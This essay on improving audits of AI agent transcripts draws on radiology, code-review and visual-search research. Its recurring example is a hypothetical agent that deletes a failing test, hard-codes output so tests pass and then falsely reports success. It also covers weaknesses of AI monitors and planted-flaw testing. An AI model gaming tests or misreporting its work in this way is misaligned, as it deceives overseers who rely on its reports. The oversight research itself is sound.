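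The checklists produced no statistically significant gain, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed one of 10 or 15 points. Still, more than half of the developers with a checklist overlooked the log weakness even though an item on their list pointed to it.

Some developers in the group without instructions said they had been looking at other things, such as the structure and readability of the code. Others didn't know enough about security to recognize the problem, and an instruction can't fix that. The experiment also couldn't show whether developers who were asked to focus on security missed more ordinary bugs, because the researchers had removed other problems from the code.

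This is the easiest measure to use in an audit. In the billing run, "look for code that makes a test pass without fixing the bug" describes the hard-coded output at step 310 much better than "look for dishonest behavior".

### Checklists and thinking aloud

In 1962, Tuddenham raised the problem of satisfaction of search and proposed that radiologists search X-rays in a systematic order. A checklist is an obvious way to make them do this, and an unexpected result led Berbaum's group to test one.

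Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000) asked 20 readers to say aloud what they were looking at as they examined chest X-rays (*Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*). Adding a nodule no longer reduced the area under the readers' ROC curves for other abnormalities, but a smaller effect remained when the team counted abnormalities that readers had missed in only one version of an image. The researchers suggested that talking had made the readers search more deliberately.

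Perhaps the readers had each made up an informal checklist to help them talk. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, therefore gave 20 other radiologists a written checklist, which listed areas in the order that readers had most often followed in the earlier study. Again, adding a nodule did not reduce accuracy on the other abnormalities. But the average area under the curve was only 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the readers who had talked. The checklist readers did badly with and without the nodule, so avoiding a drop was no benefit, and the researchers advised against using a checklist for this purpose.

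According to AuntMinnie's *A checklist*, a trade-press report, 18 of the 20 radiologists found the checklist tedious and slow. Half said they would consider using one, and these radiologists were less accurate than the rest (0.64 versus 0.71).

Neither group included people who read silently without a list, so the gap between 0.68 and 0.75 could mean that the checklist did harm, that talking helped, or that one group was more skilled.

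Readers also had to look away from the X-ray to use the written list. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, Berbaum's group had them go through a list aloud instead. Adding a nodule to the X-ray still made them reluctant to report other abnormalities, as it had when Berbaum and Krupinski tested readers without a checklist.

Adamo and colleagues wrote in their 2021 review that checklists "did affect" these errors. They seem to have left out a "not", since the sentence contrasts Berbaum's studies with one in which a checklist did help.

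That study used the task in which people search for specific objects, such as a particular rabbit, and for members of categories, such as masks. Eleven people had to answer "yes" or "no" for each of six targets before they could move on. They missed 18% of category members, compared with 30% to 35% in earlier versions with the same six targets but no checklist. They also took much longer, about 8.5 seconds per display. Targets appeared in 70% of displays instead of 50%, which may explain some of the improvement.

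Even with the checklist, people missed 4.5% of specific objects when a display contained two of them and 1.3% when it contained one. The list helped people find vaguely defined targets, but it didn't prevent what looks like satisfaction of search. Reminders didn't help. Every ten displays, the researchers had shown people a boxed object, usually a member of one of the categories, and asked whether it was a target. People nearly always answered correctly but kept missing category members when they had to search for them.

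A hospital trial of a checklist also found no benefit. AuntMinnie's *Checklist structured reporting macros don't benefit radiology residents* describes a team that added a checklist to the template for reporting facial CT scans in two New York training programs. The team compared abnormalities missed in the year before the change with those missed in the six months after.

For transcripts, a checklist seems most useful for catching flaws that auditors wouldn't otherwise think to look for. The evidence gives little reason to expect that it will keep auditors from missing a second flaw after they find the first. Thinking aloud is easy to try. An auditor in an open office could instead write one line about each block of steps, although nobody appears to have tested whether writing has the same effect as talking.

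### One kind of flaw at a time

Separate passes should counter perceptual set, because the reviewer has instructions to look for something new on each pass. Hong, Maheshwari and Wolfe (2024) tested this by having non-radiologists search simulated mammograms for masses and calcifications, either together or one after the other (*Advantages and disadvantages of sequential vs. simultaneous search*, conference presentation).

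| Images | Second-target misses, searching together | Second-target misses, separate passes | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat mammograms | 60% | 22% | 20% |
| Three-dimensional scans | 67% | 32% | 28% |

Separate passes reduced second-target misses by more than half with both kinds of image, but they added time to every image, including those with nothing to find. Hong and colleagues therefore suggest that separate passes may be worthwhile only in some important cases.

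Asking separate questions doesn't guarantee separate searches. In another version of the task with rabbits and masks, people first answered whether a specific object was present, then whether a member of a category was. They still missed 35% of category members. They spent a little over two seconds on the first question and about one on the second, so they apparently did most of their searching before the second question appeared.

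Separate passes could lengthen an audit by far more than 20% to 28%. A second full reading of a 10,000-word transcript would add 40 minutes. But a pass for hard-coded output needs to cover only the steps where the agent edited code, and a pass for false claims could start with the agent's messages to the user and work back to the tool results. Software can select those steps, which makes separate passes more practical as long as the selection doesn't leave out the flaw.

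### Hiding a find and coming back later

If people miss a second target because they are still occupied with the first, removing the first may help. Cain and Mitroff (2013), in *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search*, found that people did better on the rest of a display when the target they had found disappeared or changed to a distinctive color. Replacing it with an ordinary non-target did not help.

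Removing the target that had been found reduced misses of a second target but did not eliminate them. In *A Little Bit of History Repeating*, Cain, Biggs and colleagues (2014) also added a delay. When someone clicked on a T, the search ended. The same display came back three to five displays later without that T, and the person searched it again. The idea came partly from US airports, where screeners who spot something suspicious take it out of the bag and X-ray the bag again.

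With this procedure, both people from a university and professional airport screeners found faint second targets about as often as faint targets that appeared alone. The researchers analyzed only displays in which people had found the obvious target first, but the bias from that selection can't explain why the effect disappeared.

Each experiment had only about a dozen people, and the displays contained just 25 items. The procedure also combined a fresh search, a delay and the removal of the first target, so the result can't be attributed entirely to any one of them. The procedure adds another search each time a target is found, which takes little time when displays last at most 15 seconds.

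An auditor could mark the deletion at step 40, write a one-line note and collapse that step. After reading another transcript or two, they could search the billing run again. The collapsed step should keep its label, because the auditor needs to remember the deletion to see that the closing summary is false. Reading a few other transcripts may not be enough to make an auditor forget the first flaw, because a deleted test has a meaning and consequences that make it harder to forget than a letter T.

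Highlighting parts of the screen can also increase misses. Adamo and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists missed second targets more often on images enhanced with an injected dye than on plain X-rays. The study's researchers suspected that the bright areas drew attention away from the rest of the image. A transcript viewer that shows every failed test in red could likewise make an inconspicuous edit easier to overlook, whether a person or an AI reviewer chose what to highlight.

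### Smaller units and breaks

Dividing a long review into parts might reduce what the reviewer has to keep in mind. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase et al., 2019) reports a controlled experiment in which 28 developers and students were asked to review about 100 lines of changes to a computer game. The changes contained three bugs. Half the participants received all the changes in one pull request, while the others received two, one for a new feature and one for a reorganization of existing code.

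| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Splitting the changes did not help people find more bugs. It did reduce false alarms (p = 0.03), although there were only seven in total. The experiment kept the total amount of code the same, so it doesn't contradict research cited in the paper that found reviewers do better when changes are small. That research supports giving a reviewer less to read rather than dividing the same material into more pieces.

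Dividing a 600-step run into chapters may help auditors keep their place and stop at sensible points, though it doesn't make the run shorter. Dividing by subtask would be better than dividing every 100 steps, because a fixed boundary could separate an edit from the test result that explains it. Someone also has to check claims that span several chapters. If one auditor read the first half of the billing run and another read the second, neither would see both the deleted test and the false summary.

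Breaks are meant to counter the vigilance decrement. A half-hour rest restored detection in Mackworth's clock test, but for the mammogram readers in England, breaks mainly reset the threshold for recalling women. A break might therefore mainly loosen an auditor's criterion for reporting flaws after it has become too strict. No evidence identifies the best session length for reading transcripts. A team could start with a limit of about an hour and check whether reports become less frequent toward the end of each session.

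### Redesigning the record of a run

The tests closest to a transcript audit involve Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an AI agent uses a web browser on a person's behalf. It displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people catch the agent's mistakes, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

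In the first study, participants used the ordinary display while the agent carried out tasks for them. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three of those six participants noticed. Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive.

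For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text cited screenshots for its claims. The third listed what had to be true for the answer to be right, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers judged rightly | Average time on wrong answers |
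|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The figures in the first column represent 9, 12 and 15 catches, each out of 23. Each kind of summary also came with its own tasks, so the list of requirements may have done best because its wrong answers were easier to catch. Participants spent the longest with the list and consulted the full record more often, which could have helped too. For some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.

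The numbers are small, but participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible sequence of actions without showing whether the agent did each one properly. A flowchart of the billing run would also look reassuring: find the bug, edit the code, run the tests, report success.

The final study tested a new interface on 12 new participants. The interface combined the full record with a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Every participant used both the new interface and the ordinary one, and the researchers balanced the tasks between the two interfaces.

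| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts overall | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants were slightly more accurate with the new interface only because none of them rejected a correct answer, whereas two did with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one did not help them catch more errors.

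People who caught an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new interface, but the confidence interval includes zero. The rise in confidence among people who missed an error is a little more certain, though it too is based on 11 verdicts per interface. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

The list of requirements could have raised confidence by showing green check marks. The researchers made the lists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark if the agent falsely claimed to have met it. In the billing run, "all the original tests pass" would get a check mark. An audit tool should instead compare the actual lists of tests at the start and end, and leave an item open if the tool results don't show whether it was met.

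These studies don't measure satisfaction of search, because participants gave one verdict on each answer and did not have to list every error.

### Advice without a test

Some recommendations can be mistaken for findings because they are published alongside research. Chotai and colleagues' 2026 guidance on mammograms advises radiologists to survey the whole examination before concentrating on one abnormality, search again after evaluating it, and use a standard checklist. They illustrate the problem with real cases but do not test the advice.

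Cain's letter searches give some support for searching again. Berbaum's results count against relying on a checklist to find second abnormalities. Some evidence for surveying everything first comes from two eye-tracking studies, cited by di Biase and colleagues, in which programmers who spent longer on an initial scan of the code found bugs sooner. That is only a correlation, since better programmers may also scan more thoroughly.

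Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, offer a much longer list for people who oversee AI agents. They argue that using these systems weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. Their proposals include:

- having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- asking at important moments what evidence would change the reviewer's mind
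- grouping related actions so that people can review them together
- enforcing breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks and sharing long jobs across shifts
- keeping the job of oversight away from anyone who benefits if the output passes
- planting known errors to check whether reviewers are still alert.

Many of these ideas draw on research into other kinds of automation, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people overseeing agents, and they call for such studies. They also propose watching for falling review times as a sign of fading attention. The English mammogram readers sped up by about a quarter without a clear loss of detection, so speed alone would be weak grounds for criticizing an auditor. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring review times is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behavior to score well.

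Recording a view first seems especially suited to transcripts, because an auditor can write down what they think the agent did before reading its closing summary. This takes a few minutes.

### A procedure for the billing run

The table compares the measures that researchers have tested. The last column is inference throughout.

| Measure | Problem it targets | Result | Use on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
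| Naming the kind of flaw | Vague instructions | Code: share found rose from 12% to 54% | Easy; may narrow attention |
| Checklist | Vague or rare targets, satisfaction of search | Objects: fewer misses of vague targets. X-rays: no clear benefit for second finds | Use to define the search, not as proof of a thorough one |
| Thinking aloud | Satisfaction of search | X-rays: smaller effect, but no silent group for comparison | Write a line on each block of steps |
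| Separate passes | Satisfaction of search, especially perceptual set | Simulated mammograms: second-target misses fell by more than half | Limit each pass to the relevant steps |
| Hiding or marking a find | Resource depletion | Letters: fewer second-target misses | Fold the step away but keep a label |
| Searching again after a delay | Satisfaction of search | Letters: effect disappeared | Costly for long runs |
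| Splitting by topic | Overload | Code: no more bugs found, fewer false alarms | Split by subtask |
| Breaks | Vigilance decrement | Clock test: detection recovered | Best timing unknown |
| List of requirements and assumptions | Overload, misplaced trust | Agent runs: perhaps faster, same number of errors missed, more confidence | Build it from tool results |

An auditor who has to list every flaw in the billing run could combine them as follows.

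1. Before opening the run, write down the kinds of flaws to look for: missing or weakened tests, code written only to satisfy a test, and false claims. This rests on evidence from code review.
2. Compare the tests that existed at the start with those at the end. The missing refund test will show up at once. This is inference, although the programmers who caught silent defects in an agent's code had usually made a specific check of this sort.
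3. Read the steps in order, leaving the closing summary until later, and write a line about each subtask. The evidence for describing a search comes from X-rays and is weak. Using written notes is inference.
4. At step 40, log the deletion in one sentence, fold the step away and continue. Write the full report afterwards. Letter searches support hiding a find, while postponing the report is inference.
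5. Make a separate pass through the code edits and ask what each special case is for. This gives the auditor a second chance to notice the line at step 310. The evidence comes from simulated mammograms.
6. Write down whether the agent fixed the bug honestly, then read its closing summary and check each claim against the notes and tool results. This follows the advice of Mitchell and colleagues and has no direct test.
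7. If the run is important enough, return to it after a break or another transcript and search the steps after the deletion again. Letter searches support the delayed return, but starting from the deletion instead of the beginning is inference.

When time is short, the delayed return to the transcript is the step to drop, because it may take almost as long as the first reading and the evidence for it comes from searches that lasted seconds.

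## What do second readers, AI readers and planted flaws add?

A second reader catches some of the flaws the first one misses, but fewer than if the two missed flaws independently, because a flaw that is hard for one person to spot tends to be hard for another. AI readers can cover far more transcripts than people can, though their measured accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to poor. Marking one abnormality for radiologists did not stop them missing others, so auditors should probably read a transcript before they see an AI reader's flags. Planting flaws is the most direct way to measure how much auditors miss.

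### Two readers

Suppose two auditors as strict as Ana read the same 1,000 transcripts, and their team follows up any transcript that either reports. Each finds 50% of the flawed transcripts and wrongly reports 2.2% of the clean ones. If their errors are independent, the pair finds 75% of the flawed transcripts and wrongly reports about 4.4% of the clean ones. A single auditor who relaxed Ana's criterion until she wrongly reported 4.4% would find only 62%, so adding a second reader can catch more flaws than making one reader more lenient, for the same rate of false reports.

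Two readers' errors are rarely independent, because flaws differ in difficulty. Suppose each reader finds 90% of easy flaws and 30% of hard ones, and half the flaws are of each kind. Each reader then finds 60% overall, and the pair finds 99% of the easy flaws and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. If their errors were independent across all flaws, the pair would find 84%. Differences in difficulty this large are realistic. In the experiment with silent defects in an agent's code, the share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks.

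Two people who read in the same order are also more likely to miss the same flaws. In the code-review experiment with five short files, 61% of developers found the corner-case bug when it was in the first file and 36% when it was in the last. If two such developers worked separately in that order, at least one would find the bug 85% of the time in the first file and 59% in the last. If one of them read the files in reverse, the figure would be 75% in either position. The average gain is only about 3 points, but the bug would no longer be missed more often in the last file. Reversing the order made no measurable difference in English breast screening, where detection barely changed over a batch.

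The benefit of a second reader may depend on whether the two readers work together. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which pairs searched mammograms for rare cancers. Searching in the same room and searching separately both reduced misses, but in different ways. Pairs in the same room became better at telling cancers from normal tissue, while pairs who searched separately became more willing to report a cancer, which partly offset the effect of rarity.

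There are good reasons to keep an audit's readers apart until both have finished. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and a colleague's notes could have the same influence. A second auditor who starts with a note about the deleted test at step 40 of the billing run has also, in effect, been given a first find. Notes can help too, as when a comment about one null-value bug led far more developers to notice another. A team could get that benefit by telling its auditors which kinds of flaw have turned up in other transcripts, without passing on notes about the transcript they are reading.

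Double reading doubles the reading time, and someone has to settle the disagreements. In the English mammography trial, the two readers disagreed about roughly 3.5% of women, while screening found cancer in about 0.9%. So at least three-quarters of the disagreements were about women in whom screening found no cancer.

### Estimating what both readers missed

Auditors can also use two readers' independent lists of flaws to estimate how many flaws both readers missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology, where biologists mark some of the fish in a lake, release them, and count the marked fish in a second catch.

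Suppose auditor A finds 12 flaws, auditor B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. A found 6 of B's 10 flaws, which suggests that A finds about 60% of all flaws. If A's 12 flaws are 60% of the total, the total is 20:

estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) / shared finds = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 flaws, so about 4 remain. With such small numbers, the estimate is very uncertain. A version of the formula designed for small counts gives a total of 19.4, with a 95% range from the 16 already found to about 25, so anywhere from zero to about nine flaws could remain.

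The estimate is too low when both auditors tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose a set of transcripts contains 20 easy flaws, which each auditor finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each finds 20% of the time. On average, each auditor finds 22 flaws, 17 of which the other also finds. The formula gives 22 × 22 / 17, or about 28. Together the auditors have found 27, so they would conclude that one or two remain, when 13 do. A flaw that neither auditor can recognize doesn't affect the estimate.

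Other problems push the estimate up. If A concentrates on code and B on the agent's claims, they will find few of the same flaws and the estimated total will be too high. False alarms have the same effect because the auditors seldom raise the same ones, so the team should confirm every find before counting it. Someone also has to decide whether two differently worded reports describe the same flaw.

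Software engineers have used capture–recapture since the 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several people inspect a document or program. The estimates have tended to be too low, particularly with fewer than four inspectors, so an audit team should treat them as minimums. A low estimate is therefore weak evidence that the team has found every flaw, though a high one is still a good reason to keep reading.

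### How AI readers work

An AI reader is a language model that searches transcripts for particular kinds of flaw. CAISI (2025) gives each transcript to three of them. Their instructions list the known ways to cheat on the benchmark being checked, with examples of what to include and exclude, plus an "other" category. Each model also receives the original score and a description of the intended solution. For each kind of cheating it detects, it returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI's published results count only cases where the average confidence is at least 5.

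Averaging the models' scores removes some false alarms, but it can also hide a flaw that only one model notices. If one model scores the hard-coded output at step 310 as 10 and the other two score it as 1, the average is 4 and the flaw disappears from the results.

AISI and the company Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, a free tool for this kind of analysis. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* reports that CAISI advised on the tool's features. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* page lists two kinds of "scanner", one that runs simple searches for text patterns and one that asks a language model questions. Users can check a scanner's answers against transcripts that people have labeled. Transect, which Pilditch and colleagues built on Scout, arranges a long run on a single timeline, labels what the agent was doing at each point and links each label to the original text.

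Docent, from the research organization Transluce, is designed for exploring many runs at once. Transluce's *Docent Agent* page describes an AI agent that compares scores across a collection of runs, reads individual transcripts and writes a report citing the runs behind each claim. Transluce says another feature turns a vague term such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure for an AI judge, and that people can record their own verdicts on particular runs. The citations make it easy to check whether a reported flaw is real, but they don't help readers find flaws the report leaves out.

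AI readers have weaknesses that resemble those of human auditors. Dubois and colleagues warn in their guide that AI readers often struggle with long transcripts and can overlook material in the middle. They recommend splitting transcripts into parts, but a reader that sees only the last part of the billing run can't tell that the closing summary is false. Models also sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript, and may favor their own output or that of similar models.

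Some AI readers are designed to stop at the first hit to reduce computing costs. Such a reader would report the deletion at step 40 and never reach step 310. Dubois and colleagues considered this design for detecting refusals but rejected it, because an agent may refuse at first and then do the task.

### How accurate AI readers are

Refusals were easy to detect. Dubois and colleagues first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but this missed refusals that used different words. They then used a language model, which achieved an F1 score of 0.998 on 400 transcripts. F1 combines the share of refusals caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A single researcher supplied the correct labels. The guide names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, so it's unclear which one produced the score.

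Less obvious flaws are much harder to detect. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, used Inspect Scout to look for four problems that can invalidate a test of an AI agent. The agent may be able to get at the answer without doing the task ("ground truth access"), the tools may be broken, the answers may be easy to guess, or the instructions about the answer's format may be unclear. The table compares the AI readers' flags with human verdicts on a sample of transcripts, with the results adjusted to represent the full set.

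| Problem | GPT-5.4: hits / false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4.6: hits / false alarms | Flag from either: hits / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 70% / 16% | 42% / 5% | 75% / 20% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% / 3% | 45% / 11% | 61% / 13% |
| Guessable answers | 93% / 14% | 44% / 6% | 93% / 17% |
| Broken tools | 74% / 11% | 17% / 8% | 78% / 17% |

F1 scores for the individual models ranged from 0.14 to 0.74. Broken tools were rare, so even with GPT-5.4's modest false-alarm rate, only about one in six of its broken-tool flags was correct. Many errors came from missing context. In one benchmark, for example, agents are supposed to install missing software themselves, but GPT-5.4 often reported it as a broken tool.

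These figures are rough. The 74% hit rate for broken tools has a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 100%. The human graders could also see the AI readers' output, which may have influenced their verdicts. Dubois and colleagues advise against showing graders this output. They also recommend checking some of the transcripts that the AI reader passed, as Mohl and colleagues did. Newer models or better instructions might improve the results. The AI readers did find real problems that random spot checks would probably have missed. In one transcript, the agent found a bug's official fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments.

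How a team uses an AI reader matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are flawed and the reader flags transcripts at GPT-5.4's rates for ground truth access. It will flag 70 flawed transcripts and 144 clean ones. An auditor who reads only those 214 has far less to read, and about a third of them are flawed instead of a tenth, which should reduce the effect of rarity. But the auditor never sees the other 30 flawed transcripts. Sending people everything isn't necessarily safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who tired as cases accumulated, and that reviewer let more dangerous actions through when asked to check all of them.

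### AI readers with the same blind spots

Using two AI models is a form of double reading, so the overlap in what they flag shows whether they miss the same flaws. Mohl and colleagues developed their AI readers using transcripts that people had graded without seeing any AI output. The table applies capture–recapture to the flawed transcripts that each model correctly flagged.

| Problem | GPT-5.4 found | Sonnet 4.6 found | Both found | Estimated total | Total according to human graders |
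|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth access | 17 | 15 | 12 | 21 | 32 |
| Unclear answer format | 4 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 18 |
| Guessable answers | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Broken tools | 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 10 |

The capture–recapture estimate was too low for three of the four problems. For ground truth access, the two models together found 20 flawed transcripts, so the method would give an estimate of about one more. The human graders had found 12 more. If they also missed some, the estimate was even further below the true number.

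Running the same model twice probably adds even less. For ground truth access, two runs of GPT-5.4 agreed more closely than GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 did. A person and an AI reader might make a better pair than two models, because they are likely to fail for different reasons. A team could test this by comparing how much each pair's findings overlap on transcripts with known flaws.

### Does a machine's flag count as a first find?

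For decades, radiologists have used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. If resource depletion is the main cause of satisfaction of search, marking the first abnormality might leave radiologists more attention for the rest of the image. But if the main cause is early termination, the mark could do as much harm as finding the abnormality unaided.

In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) simulated software that marked every lung nodule and never made a mistake. Sixteen readers examined 57 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. With the nodule present, the area under the readers' ROC curves for other abnormalities still fell from 0.68 to 0.65. This drop did not differ significantly from the one in an earlier experiment without marks (p = 0.52).

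Even perfect marks did not prevent satisfaction of search. Readers also seemed stricter about reporting other abnormalities than in the earlier experiments (p = 0.052), and Berbaum and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched less for them. The experiment doesn't show whether a mark is better or worse than an unaided find, because the comparison was with a separate experiment and could have missed a real difference. In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues also conclude that computer-aided detection made no difference, with one study as a possible exception.

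*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a 2026 article on AI in breast imaging, describes a hypothetical case of this danger. The AI system and the radiologist both identify a suspicious lesion in one breast, and the radiologist then stops searching and misses a cluster of suspicious calcifications in the other. The case is plausible, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

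An AI reader's flag on the billing run could have the same effect. If the AI reader flags only the deleted test, the auditor still has to check the deletion and write it up, and may then feel finished with the run. The hard-coded output would be at greatest risk of being missed, because it has no flag and the auditor's attention is on the deletion.

### Before, during or after the human read

Kunar tested when to show people the computer's marks. In each condition, students with no medical training searched 1,000 mammograms, a tenth of which contained a cancer. The marks were deliberately unreliable. Of the images with cancer, 60% had a mark on the cancer, 20% had a mark in the wrong place, and the rest had no mark. A quarter of the images without cancer had a mark.

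| Experiment | When people saw the marks | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | With the image | 26% | 30% |
| First | After a first answer, if they asked | 32% | 17% |
| Second | With the image | 29% | No significant difference between the two |
| Second | Always after a first answer | 21% | No significant difference between the two |

People who could choose whether to see the marks asked for them only 34% of the time, so an optional AI reader may go largely unused. Showing everyone the marks after they had given a first answer produced the fewest misses, and Kunar recommends this as the default. US regulators require radiologists to read the image unaided first.

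The evidence for this order is weaker than it looks, because most of the improvement came from images where the mark was in the wrong place. People reported only whether a cancer was present, not where it was, so someone who saw nothing at first, then trusted a misplaced mark and changed their answer to "present", would have counted as finding the cancer. The second look lasted only half a second on average, which leaves little time for a new search. When a cancer had no mark, the order made no significant difference. An audit team running a similar comparison should count a hit only if the auditor identifies the right step.

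Showing the marks later also has drawbacks. People missed 11% of correctly marked cancers when the mark came after their first answer, compared with 6% when it came with the image, perhaps because they were reluctant to change their minds. Kunar also cites an eye-tracking study in which people examined less of the image when they knew computer marks would follow. Auditors might likewise skim if they expect an AI reader to catch whatever they miss.

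Another option is to wait until the human report is finished, then have the AI show only what the report leaves out. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes software that compared 25,104 chest X-rays from two hospitals with the radiologists' completed reports. The software found discrepancies in 5,289 cases. An outside radiologist judged that 47 of these involved an important missed finding, and the hospitals' radiologists confirmed 35, most of them lung nodules.

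That is about one confirmed miss for every 150 discrepancies. The outside radiologist ruled out most of the others, so the approach would take a lot of expert time without a quick first check. The study also can't show how many abnormalities both the radiologists and the software missed. But this kind of check can't distract anyone from the original search, because it happens afterward.

For transcripts, the auditor could submit a list of flaws and then see any AI flags that are not on it. The team should keep the first list to measure what the auditor finds unaided. If there are too many transcripts to read, the team can still use AI flags to choose which ones a person reads. The software could hide which step it flagged until the auditor has finished. This arrangement is an inference from the radiology experiments, and nobody appears to have tested it on transcripts.

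### Planted flaws

Airports routinely test baggage screeners with planted threats. In threat-image projection, the X-ray software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was a test, whether or not they caught it. The software records each screener's hits and misses.

Planting flaws makes them more common, which should make auditors more willing to report them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a real flaw and the team plants flaws in another 80, raising the share with flaws from 2% to 10%. Suppose also that an auditor has a d′ of 2, can't tell real flaws from planted ones, and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. The auditor's ideal criterion then falls, which cuts the expected misses among the 20 real flaws from about 17 to 11 but raises the number of clean transcripts wrongly reported from about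 2 to 16. In Wolfe's laboratory searches, bursts of common targets also reduced misses and increased false alarms.

Planted flaws also let auditors see what they missed, which they otherwise seldom learn, and let the team estimate the auditors' hit rate. If auditors find 24 of 40 planted flaws, the estimate is 60%, with a margin of about 15 percentage points either way. With 100 planted flaws, the margin is about 10 points. Collecting 100 real flaws would take much longer, since Mohl and colleagues calculate that a team would have to screen about 1,000 transcripts if a tenth of them were flawed.

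Knowing the hit rate makes it possible to interpret an audit that finds nothing. Let p be the share of transcripts that are flawed and H the hit rate. The chance of finding no flaws in n transcripts is (1 − pH)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of transcripts are flawed, a team must find nothing in this many:

| Auditors' hit rate | Transcripts needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 59 |
| 80% | 74 |
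| 50% | 119 |

This assumes that the transcripts are a random sample and that someone has ruled out any false alarms.

The hit rate for planted flaws applies to real ones only if the two are equally hard to find. Mohl and colleagues ran into this problem when creating flawed transcripts for testing. They gave agents access to the correct solution, but the agents often did the task honestly anyway. When they told an agent to reveal that it had the solution, the AI readers nearly always flagged the transcript, but such announcements were unrealistic. A team that plants only obvious flaws would overestimate how well its auditors do.

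Auditors may also learn to recognize planted flaws, for instance if the inserted text has a different style or later steps don't reflect it. They could then do well on the tests without getting better at finding real flaws, and they might dismiss a real flaw as another test. Realistic planted flaws take a lot of work to make, since the rest of the transcript has to be consistent with them. Auditors also spend time reporting and explaining flaws that never happened.

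A planted flaw can also make an auditor miss a real one. If the auditor finds the planted flaw and relaxes, the test itself may cause satisfaction of search. The software should reveal the planted flaw only after the auditor has submitted a full report, and the team should have someone reread the original transcript without the planted flaw.

The right number of planted flaws depends on their purpose. To measure how auditors normally perform, a team should plant few enough to leave the overall rate of flaws almost unchanged, as researchers did when they added 100 test cases to a hospital's mammograms. Raising auditors' expectation of finding flaws takes many more, and the resulting hit rate would apply only to audits that also plant that many.

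### A test on a team's own transcripts

Planted flaws would also let a team test directly for satisfaction of search. The team would need sets of three matched runs, one with an obvious flaw, one with a subtle flaw and one with both. In the run with both, the obvious flaw should come first, so that an auditor reading in order can find it before reaching the subtle one.

The test could run as follows:

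1. Make 36 triplets from different runs, varying the distance between the two flaws and whether they are of the same kind. Add 12 clean runs so that auditors can't assume every transcript is flawed.
2. Divide the auditors into three groups. Each group reads all 36 runs, 12 in each version, and nobody sees two versions of the same run.
3. Ask for every flaw and its step number. Record how long each step is on screen, and don't reveal which flaws were planted until the end.
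4. Compare how often auditors find the quiet flaw with and without the loud one, using every reading to avoid the bias that Becker and colleagues identified.

The number of auditors depends on the size of the drop the team wants to detect. Suppose auditors find the quiet flaw 60% of the time when it is alone and 50% when the loud flaw is also present. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level, the number of readings of each version, if all readings were independent, would be:

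n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

Readings by the same auditor aren't independent, and some auditors will be more prone to the effect than others. If the size of the drop varies between auditors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each auditor reads 12 runs in each version, the number of auditors needed is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)/12 + 0.1²] / 0.1² ≈ 40

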